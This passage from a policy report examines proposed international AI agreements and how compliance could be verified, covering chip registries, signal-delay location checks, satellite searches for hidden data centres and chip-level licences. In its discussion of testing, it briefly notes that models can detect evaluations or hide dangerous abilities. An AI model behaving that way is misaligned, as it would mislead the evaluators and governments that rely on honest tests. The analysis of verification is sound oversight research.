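Because the Council acts only by consensus, China or the United States could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, or block a finding against itself. The procedure would therefore work best against smaller countries, although the treaty depends above all on trust between China and the United States.

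The draft allows a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence to take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission, including sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more credible and makes misuse easier to identify. But a country under attack may retaliate despite its promise, particularly if it believes the evidence is wrong. The more the system depends on this clause, the more reliable its verification has to be.

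A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea withdrew from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

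Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. That is plausible if superintelligence is close and a few people would control it, but the argument is much weaker if either is doubtful.

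The plan is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. They warned that once models could automate much of this research, an agreement would also need to control inference, with more intrusive checks. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and although coding is only part of research, a treaty that leaves existing models running would no longer be as safe as they assumed.

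### A lighter agreement based on testing

The Venice proposals would require much less of Tarn. It could keep its 20,000 chips and train as large a model as it liked if it registered the model and regularly tested it for dangerous abilities. The authorities would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. Tarn would need only limited testing while its model stayed below these thresholds. If the model crossed one, Tarn would have to present a detailed safety case, and its government could require independent experts to approve that case before Tarn trained the model further or released it.

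Tarn would answer mainly to its own government. An international body would make sure each country had a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. At first, foreign inspectors would not need to see Tarn's code. The signers hoped better verification methods would later let countries check one another's safety claims and declared training runs.

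This is cheaper and easier to accept, and it restricts only models that show signs of danger, whereas a compute limit also stops harmless ones. But the approach depends on reliable tests. The Venice signers themselves said that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test for known dangers cannot reveal an unknown one. Scher and colleagues object that a test can find a dangerous ability only after someone has built a model that has it.

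The choice depends largely on how dangerous abilities would emerge. Shared warnings give governments time to act if those abilities develop gradually and show up in tests, but only a limit set in advance would help if they appear suddenly or a model hides them.

Cyberattacks are the best evidence so far, and they don't fully support either side. Testers saw the danger growing and warned of it, but nobody was obliged to act, and the London signers concluded that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. A lighter agreement would therefore need binding responses as well as shared tests, which is presumably why the signers wanted a legal compact.

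### Who would run an agreement?

Many proposals include a new international agency, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several. Belfield's plan combines an International AI Agency with national rules based on compute, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and a partnership of US-led allies to develop advanced AI. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty would commit its members to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the compute limit. The body proposed in Venice would begin as a forum for national regulators and might take on verification later.

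These agencies would differ most in whom they answer to. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each hold a veto over the technical body, so it could act quickly when they agree but hardly at all when they do not. A forum of regulators would include more countries but have less power to begin with.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to promote innovation, help poorer countries share in AI, and coordinate governance; they did not include inspection. Concordia AI found few details about the plans and no timetable.

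A new agency alone would not solve the technical problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals all rely on tools not yet good enough for governments to depend on, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

### What governments and companies have accepted

Governments have accepted much less than these plans ask for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds above which an AI model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. They also promised to make their safety tests compatible. The thresholds had not yet been set, so outsiders had nothing to check.

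The United States and China also agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. This was an important commitment between rivals, but it concerns how each country commands its own nuclear forces, and it is hard to see how an outsider could verify that either is complying.

By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had made voluntary commitments to measures such as safety testing and dedicated safety teams. A website lists 43 common practices for carrying out these commitments. Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to show what any one company was doing, so outsiders could not use them to check compliance.

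China's leaders have since spoken more directly about the danger. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements compiled by MIRI, the institute that proposed the strictest treaty. Contributors to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, were more cautious. One called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubted that it showed the same concern as Western safety researchers have. In a Communist Party journal published the day before, "human control" seemed to include protecting human judgement and power in society more broadly. The two governments could therefore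 agree to keep AI under human control but mean different things by it, and the speech itself does not give inspectors any access.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a meeting in Shenzhen followed in November. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but on its own it provides no outside check, because each government chooses what to report.

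Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty includes a suggested path of six stages, which helps to show how far this is from a verified limit. The second stage includes secure channels between senior officials, annual confidential reports on the location and capacity of data centres, and advance notice of the largest training runs. Each country could compare the reports and notices with its own intelligence. Limits, and tests of the methods for verifying them, come in the third stage.

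The US government also reached an accord with six AI companies in September. Such an accord can help the government oversee American developers, but it gives China no evidence that those developers are holding back unless Chinese officials, or an independent body they trust, can examine the results. The same would be true in reverse of an agreement between China's government and Chinese companies.

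The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 comes closer to an outside check. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. But they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so outside testers would have no agreed standard to apply. The United States and China did not sign, so the Call does not address the rivalry that makes countries reluctant to slow down. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign either.

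Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wants independent oversight to support it, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have so far not accepted his request. Even if they met his deadline, the framework would arrive almost a year after the date set by the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They would also have to decide whether "oversight" means reading countries' reports on themselves or sending inspectors to their data centres.

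## How could undeclared AI chips and data centres be found?

Inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about, so a country that wanted to cheat might put its chips in an undeclared one. A verifier can track every new chip from the factory so that none reaches a secret site, and can search for chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as two of the three problems that any compute limit has to solve. The third is stopping known data centres from breaking the rules. They think governments could already track new chips, but that finding hidden ones becomes practically impossible once the clusters are small enough.

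Most proposals concentrate on known data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the four plans with a numerical compute limit, *Keep the Future Human* and the "Compute Pause Button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, have no measures for finding hidden chips.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Very few companies handle an AI chip before its first sale. TSMC makes almost all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore record the serial number of nearly every new AI chip.

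Inspectors could get a second count of chips from the three memory makers' sales. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the makers report selling six million stacks. The packaging plants should have produced about a million chips, so if they declare only 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 100,000. The counts would never match exactly, because some parts fail during production. If inspectors had to accept an unexplained loss of 2%, 20,000 chips in every million could go undeclared, as many as the hypothetical company Tarn owns. Inspectors would therefore have to count the defective parts too.

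In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any factory that refused tracking would have to stop production, and nobody could send chips or chipmaking machines outside the monitored system without special permission. They think a secret factory is unrealistic today because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex. Known factories in China may be a bigger problem. China is expanding its chip production, so an agreement would need inspectors there too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's inspections.

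Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Under US law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows that the reseller means to divert the chips. Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually use a shell company in a third country to import chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China.

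Before selling AI chips, the seller can investigate who really owns the buyer and whether the order makes sense for its business. After the sale, an auditor can pick chips at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping records and the receiving warehouse's log. A well-designed front company can still pass the investigation, and forged documents can defeat the audit.

These checks work much better with a central registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. The United States does not have one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has records of what exporters shipped but generally not of what each site holds now. A full registry would need the cooperation of foreign governments and resellers.

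With a registry, the verifier can demand to see particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose Tarn has secretly moved 5,000 of its 20,000 registered chips abroad. Each chip chosen then has a one-in-four chance of being missing, so ten requests would have about a 94% chance of exposing Tarn (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Smaller diversions take many more requests to detect. If only 200 chips are missing, ten requests would have about a 10% chance of exposing Tarn, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300.

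The registry also has to record chips that fail or that owners scrap. An owner could report a working chip as destroyed, so the verifier would need to see the remains. The verifier could also compare reported failures with the normal rate. At a US supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate Tarn would lose about 90 of its 20,000 chips a year, so a report of 900 failures would be suspicious.

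### What the export study found

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks that the US government could introduce within about a year, including those above. They rate three as highly effective: visits to data centres, random return requests, and location checks by signal delay. They give low ratings to checks of shipping documents and of a buyer's line of business, because a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat either. Video inspections, investigations of buyers and audits of cloud companies get ratings in between. They based the ratings on their judgement and did not test any of the checks.

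One recent case suggests that visits are rated too highly. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left the country. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment runs. They also propose having a chip prove its identity cryptographically when its serial number is in doubt.

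Checks designed for export controls are also less useful for an agreement between states, because verifying a limit on AI development requires knowing which building a chip is in, not just which country. If Tarn hid chips in a warehouse 50 km from its declared data centre, it could deliver any of them to the embassy within a day and pass the test. Of the three highly rated checks, only a visit would show that the chips were missing from the declared site.

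### Measuring distance by signal delay

Modern AI chips hold a secret key with which they can prove their identity. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip uses its key to answer. The server measures how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds

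distance ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 km.

An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. An answer in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it, and is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. But an answer in 25 milliseconds only puts the chip within 2,500 km of Singapore, an area that includes both Malaysia and part of southern China. The chip may be in China, or it may be in Malaysia on a slow network, so an answer this slow is only a reason to look further.

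Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports compulsory location checks, describes using a dozen or more. The result is still a region, not an address, and it does not show who controls the chip or what it is doing.

The method depends on the key staying inside the chip and on nobody tampering with the landmarks. An unusually fast connection can also mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays. The formula above is safer because it uses the maximum speed in ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond answer, which still rules out Hainan.

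The larger problem with using signal delay to locate chips is that a chip can answer only when it is switched on and connected. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, or a secret cluster with no outside connection. If a registered chip stopped answering, the verifier would have to treat that as a warning and go to find out why, but it would not notice the silence of a chip that had never been registered.

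Location checks would be cheap. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that changing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million. It also expects the checks to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Satellite navigation is not a good substitute because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

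### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of the signal-delay check on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays to servers that Nvidia runs. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald reported that this version was still under development and would appear first on the company's Blackwell chips. Nvidia presents its software for managing data centres as opt-in, and smugglers would not choose to use it. An international agreement would also need landmark servers that both sides trusted. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, so they are unlikely to rely on servers run by an American company.

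The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The text borrows language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). As of 9 December the requirements were not yet law, but the House could vote on the defence bill within days.

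The committee's version of the Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks by signal delay. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits and legal attestations as other possible ways to comply, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the deadline for the first checks had moved from 180 days after enactment to a year, and that stronger checks might not be required for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, which might give owners time to prepare. A registry of every exported chip would be optional, though it would probably be the most useful part of the Act for a later international agreement.

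The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop".

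A working prototype exists and Nvidia has its own project under way, so there is little reason to doubt that a basic version can be built. No test has settled whether it would withstand a determined government. Opponents also argue that foreign customers might avoid American chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. That is more plausible for customers who could manage with weaker chips, since Huawei's were still well behind when Transformer reported the argument.

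If Congress passes the requirements, they would apply only to chips that leave the United States. China would get no information about American data centres, and the United States would get none about chips that China makes itself. But the requirements would test, in practice and on a large scale, tools that an agreement could use later.

### Chips that are already in use

Inspectors did not record the chips now in use when they left the factory, so a verifier would have to trace them through sales records and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

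A chip's owner can be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, or about three million. The catalogue deliberately covers only the largest and most visible sites, so a full search would find more. Under an agreement, the big American companies would presumably declare the rest of theirs.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though it is an informed guess. The figure is not very reassuring, since a million chips would be enough for 50 clusters the size of Tarn's. Such a stock could build up through smuggling. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.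 That would be roughly 32,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025.

If a verifier could track every new chip, it would need to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. It could not wait for hidden chips to wear out, because if they failed at the 0.45% a year seen at the supercomputing centre, a secret cluster would lose less than 5% of its chips in ten years.

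### Searching from outside

In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because it concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. A verifier of AI limits would also need ways to search for undeclared data centres.

The best clue is heat. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and from above, the equipment that removes it is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a satellite would see at different sizes:

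| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Few of this size: only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

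They conclude that a verifier could find most undisguised clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. These size limits are based on how the equipment looks. Infrared cameras on satellites can also show which equipment is warm, but the limits don't come from a test of infrared imaging.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one openly published program, which Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

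They also do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. If it wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, a search of a country with a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

Electricity records could also help, because a data centre draws a high and steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A utility company would certainly notice a 10 MW customer, but it might not know what the customer was doing. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and one estimate, probably an undercount, is that 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of businesses in the United States alone. The verifier would also need the utility's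 cooperation, which a hostile government could block, and a site that generates its own power would leave no record with a utility.

Satellite images and power records together would reveal more hidden sites than either would alone. If each missed half of the sites, and their misses were unrelated, only a quarter would go undetected. But an owner who hides a site from satellites will probably also try to hide its power use, so the real improvement would be smaller.

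Other methods mainly help confirm a suspicion. Sensors can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but only from close by. Internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the building. Whistleblowers could direct a search to the right place. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

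### Which limits could a search enforce?

These size limits all assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners deliberately conceal them, hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that how much an owner could hide is very uncertain and that concealment needs more study.

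Even if owners did nothing to conceal their data centres, searches from outside would help to enforce some of the proposed agreements much more than others. A secret cluster of just under 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about three days. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set their bans. Searches could therefore help to enforce those two looser bans, at least until better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues' treaty would also require owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A group that size draws about 16 kilowatts, far too little for satellites or power records to reveal, so enforcing the rule would depend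 almost entirely on tracing chips and on people who know where they are.

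## What checks could be built into AI chips and their servers?

Engineers could build AI chips that need regular permission to run. A hidden cluster would then slow down or stop when its permission expired, even if the verifier never found it. Engineers could also build chips that sign records of their own work, which would help a verifier check the data centres it already knows about. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually cover all four of the verifier's tasks. The signed records could be more exact than any outside measurement, because the chips handle the code and data directly. But the records are only as trustworthy as the chips, and current AI chips are probably not secure enough to convince a hostile government.

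### Secure boot and Confidential Computing

Both features rely on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

Secure boot controls which basic software a chip can start. The maker stores a public key in the chip, along with a small start-up program that nobody can edit. When the chip powers on, this program checks the signature on the firmware, the software that operates the hardware. If the signature is valid, the firmware loads and then checks the operating system in the same way. Otherwise, the chip does not start.

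For verification, the approved software would include a program that records the chip's work, and the owner could not swap it for a version that leaves things out. The chip would sign these records with its own secret key, which even the owner could not read. Normally the chip's maker decides which software to approve. A verifier that distrusted the maker would want to make that decision itself, and Baker and colleagues think changing the keys might allow this.

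Confidential Computing builds on secure boot to let two parties use their secrets together without revealing them to each other. Suppose the verifier has a secret test and Tarn has a secret model. They agree on a program to run the test, and both read its code. The chip produces a signature proving that it is running exactly that program. Each side encrypts its secret so that only this program on this chip can decrypt it. The program runs the test and outputs only a signed result, such as "pass".

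Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reported that as of April 2025 Nvidia's early version did not support jobs that use several servers, which include every large training run. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support larger jobs.

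### One certificate from start to finish

With these features, Tarn's chips could sign a workload certificate stating which code, data and model produced a result. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure that would work roughly like this for a training run:

1. Tarn loads the job and declares that it is a training run. It also declares where in the chips' memory the weights and the training data will be. The chips receive the code anyway, so Tarn does not have to declare it separately.
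2. Each chip checks that the other chips in the job are running the approved software. Otherwise Tarn could add an altered chip that passes on data without recording it.
3. While the job runs, the approved software compares Tarn's declaration with what the chips are doing. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their changes to the weights. If the numbers that Tarn calls weights play no part in this, the declaration is false.
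4. When the job ends, the chips sign the certificate. It does not have to contain the weights or data. A hash of each is enough, meaning a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the original.
5. The verifier checks the signature. A protected program then computes the hash of the model that Tarn has submitted for testing and compares it with the hash in the certificate. If they match, the verifier is testing the model that this training run produced.

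The third step is the hardest. Tarn could disguise the weights of a forbidden model, for instance by encoding them in harmless-looking output, so the software cannot rely on Tarn's labels or on what leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A limited open-source version of workload certificates already exists. Petrie and Aarne describe similar commercial work, in which the hardware signs a record of the software and data it loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm that they are genuine, but has to read them to find out whether the job was allowed, which reveals Tarn's secrets.

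### Why every job needs a certificate

Suppose Tarn trains a dangerous model and a weaker one, and gives the verifier only the weaker model and its certificate. The signature is genuine and everything in the certificate is true, but nobody tests the dangerous model. The verifier therefore has to know that it has received a certificate for every job. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to establish this:

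- Each chip keeps a permanent count of its certificates, for example by burning out tiny fuses that nobody can restore. If the count is 41 and Tarn hands over 40, one is missing.
- The chips stay switched on and keep all their certificates in memory. The verifier gives each chip a password when it starts and asks for it later. A chip that has restarted in the meantime no longer has the password.
- Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job took. If the certificates add up to less than Tarn's chips could supply, Tarn has to explain the rest.
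- The chips slow down unless the verifier confirms that it has received their latest certificates.

The chip-hour total is the easiest to compare with outside evidence, because inspectors can count the chips. The other three methods depend almost entirely on the chips' security, so an owner who broke into the chips could probably defeat all three.

### Licences, caps and off-switches

Other features would limit what a chip can do. The most developed idea is an expiring licence, signed by some authority. A chip would run normally while its licence was valid, and would slow down or stop if no renewal arrived. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by RAND researchers in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, Tarn's 20,000 chips would do the work of 200. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features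 in a similar way.

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the reason to use an expiring licence to switch off a chip is that the owner controls what information reaches it. The owner could block an order to stop, but could not forge a licence renewal.

The licence also has to expire before the owner could finish a secret training run. Tarn's cluster would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, so a three-month licence would not prevent a run of that size. Shorter licences would make honest owners more dependent on the authority that renews them. A licence could instead allow a fixed amount of computation, however long that took.

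James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a licence of this kind. The design would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence containing that number, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it reaches zero the block shuts down its circuit. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one after another. According to Ansari, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves too little room for protection against physical attacks. A faulty block could also disable an honest owner's chip.

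A speed cap would limit how many operations a chip performs per second. H100s already count operations, and chipmakers could add a maximum. But chipmakers designed the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

A cap on the speed of the links between chips is meant to stop owners from combining them into large clusters. In one proposal, chips could exchange data at full speed within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte (GB) per second outside it. An H100 can exchange up to 900 GB per second with its neighbours. But newer training methods need far less communication. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and that in one such run the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

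By a rough calculation, this weakens the cap much more for smaller models than for very large ones. At two bytes per weight, a model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 GB, which would pass through a 1 GB per second link in 20 seconds. If the chips exchanged one full copy every 38 minutes, the cap would hardly slow training. A model 100 times larger would need about 33 minutes for each exchange, and its chips would spend nearly half their time waiting. That delay would last until developers found ways to exchange less data.

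Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on links in five of the eight proposals they compared, off-switches in four, expiring licences in three and speed caps in two. They point out that switching off a monitored data centre is much simpler, because inspectors can cut the power to the whole building. Licences would do most to control chips that have left such buildings, but would do nothing about a hidden cluster of older chips made without the licensing feature.

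### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Petrie and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a design they call a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip, or a group of chips, inside an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this "guarantee processor", which would check them and sign certificates. It could also block any job that broke agreed rules. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that every government could inspect it, which chipmakers probably wouldn't allow for the AI chip itself.

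The enclosure protects both processors. One version has a fine electrical mesh in its walls. If someone cuts the mesh, its electrical properties change and the device erases its secret keys. The device could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

Whether a device should disable itself when someone tampers with it depends on the kind of cheating a verifier expects. A seal that shows signs of tampering is enough to deter a government that wants to cheat in secret, but only a chip that disables itself would stop one that openly abandons the agreement. Petrie and Aarne judge that national agencies could probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. An enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from an AI chip without leaving an opening for tools.

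To enforce a limit on training, for example, each guarantee processor would keep a list of how much work every chip had contributed to the data it was handling, and send that list with the data. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. A list records each chip's work separately, so A's 2,000 operations can be counted only once. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

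Tarn might try to get around the limit by stopping just below it and bringing the partly trained model back as "new data" for another run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect large amounts of incoming data, or that the devices delay it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting. Honest developers would also have to wait to train on new data that auditors had not inspected.

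Several governments would control the rules together. A device would accept new rules only if enough of the governments, such as three out of five, had signed them. The governments could require more signatures to change the rules completely than to make a small adjustment to a limit.

No device of this kind could enforce some rules. A model that searches for flaws in software performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Developers could also spread a system across several smaller models, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues therefore doubt that early versions could enforce everything automatically and expect governments to need some inspections as well.

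Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. Their estimates make this unlikely for built-in versions. They estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started now, the older chips would stop being useful for that purpose between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Even then, people could use them to exceed a low limit, such as the one in the strictest proposed treaty.

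Adding devices to existing servers would be faster than building them into chips. Petrie and Aarne think the best place may be the network card, which handles traffic between servers and which other companies can already replace. But an attacker could separate an added device from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

### How close are these tools to being ready?

Ansari's April 2026 study grades 20 tools for controlling AI hardware. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. The grades run from "currently deployable", for tools with at least a working prototype, to "speculative", for ideas with no clear way to build them. Some tools have different grades for different versions. The table gives examples.

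| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; power monitoring; on-site inspection; export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Chip registries; software location checks; limits on the size of clusters |
| Requires research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip; certificates based on Confidential Computing; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEGs; off-switches |
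| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs with several parties' keys; built-in caps on links between chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would most need are among the least developed, particularly FLOP counting, proof of training and off-switches. The study cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such tools, and four more years to get them into wide use. China and others are also trying to make their own advanced chips. If they succeed, a few companies and governments will no longer be able to decide what goes into every chip.

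Ansari based the grades on published work rather than hardware tests and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so some grades may be slightly too low. For example, Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures power use, although it is far from a complete device. On-site inspection, which Ansari considers ready, could also partly replace the missing tools.

### Could rival governments trust the chips?

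The record of hardware security is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related features. But Apple has made secure boot on the iPhone much harder to defeat than it was in the early 2010s. Baker and colleagues note that chipmakers often have to choose between speed and security, and that their customers mostly pay for speed.

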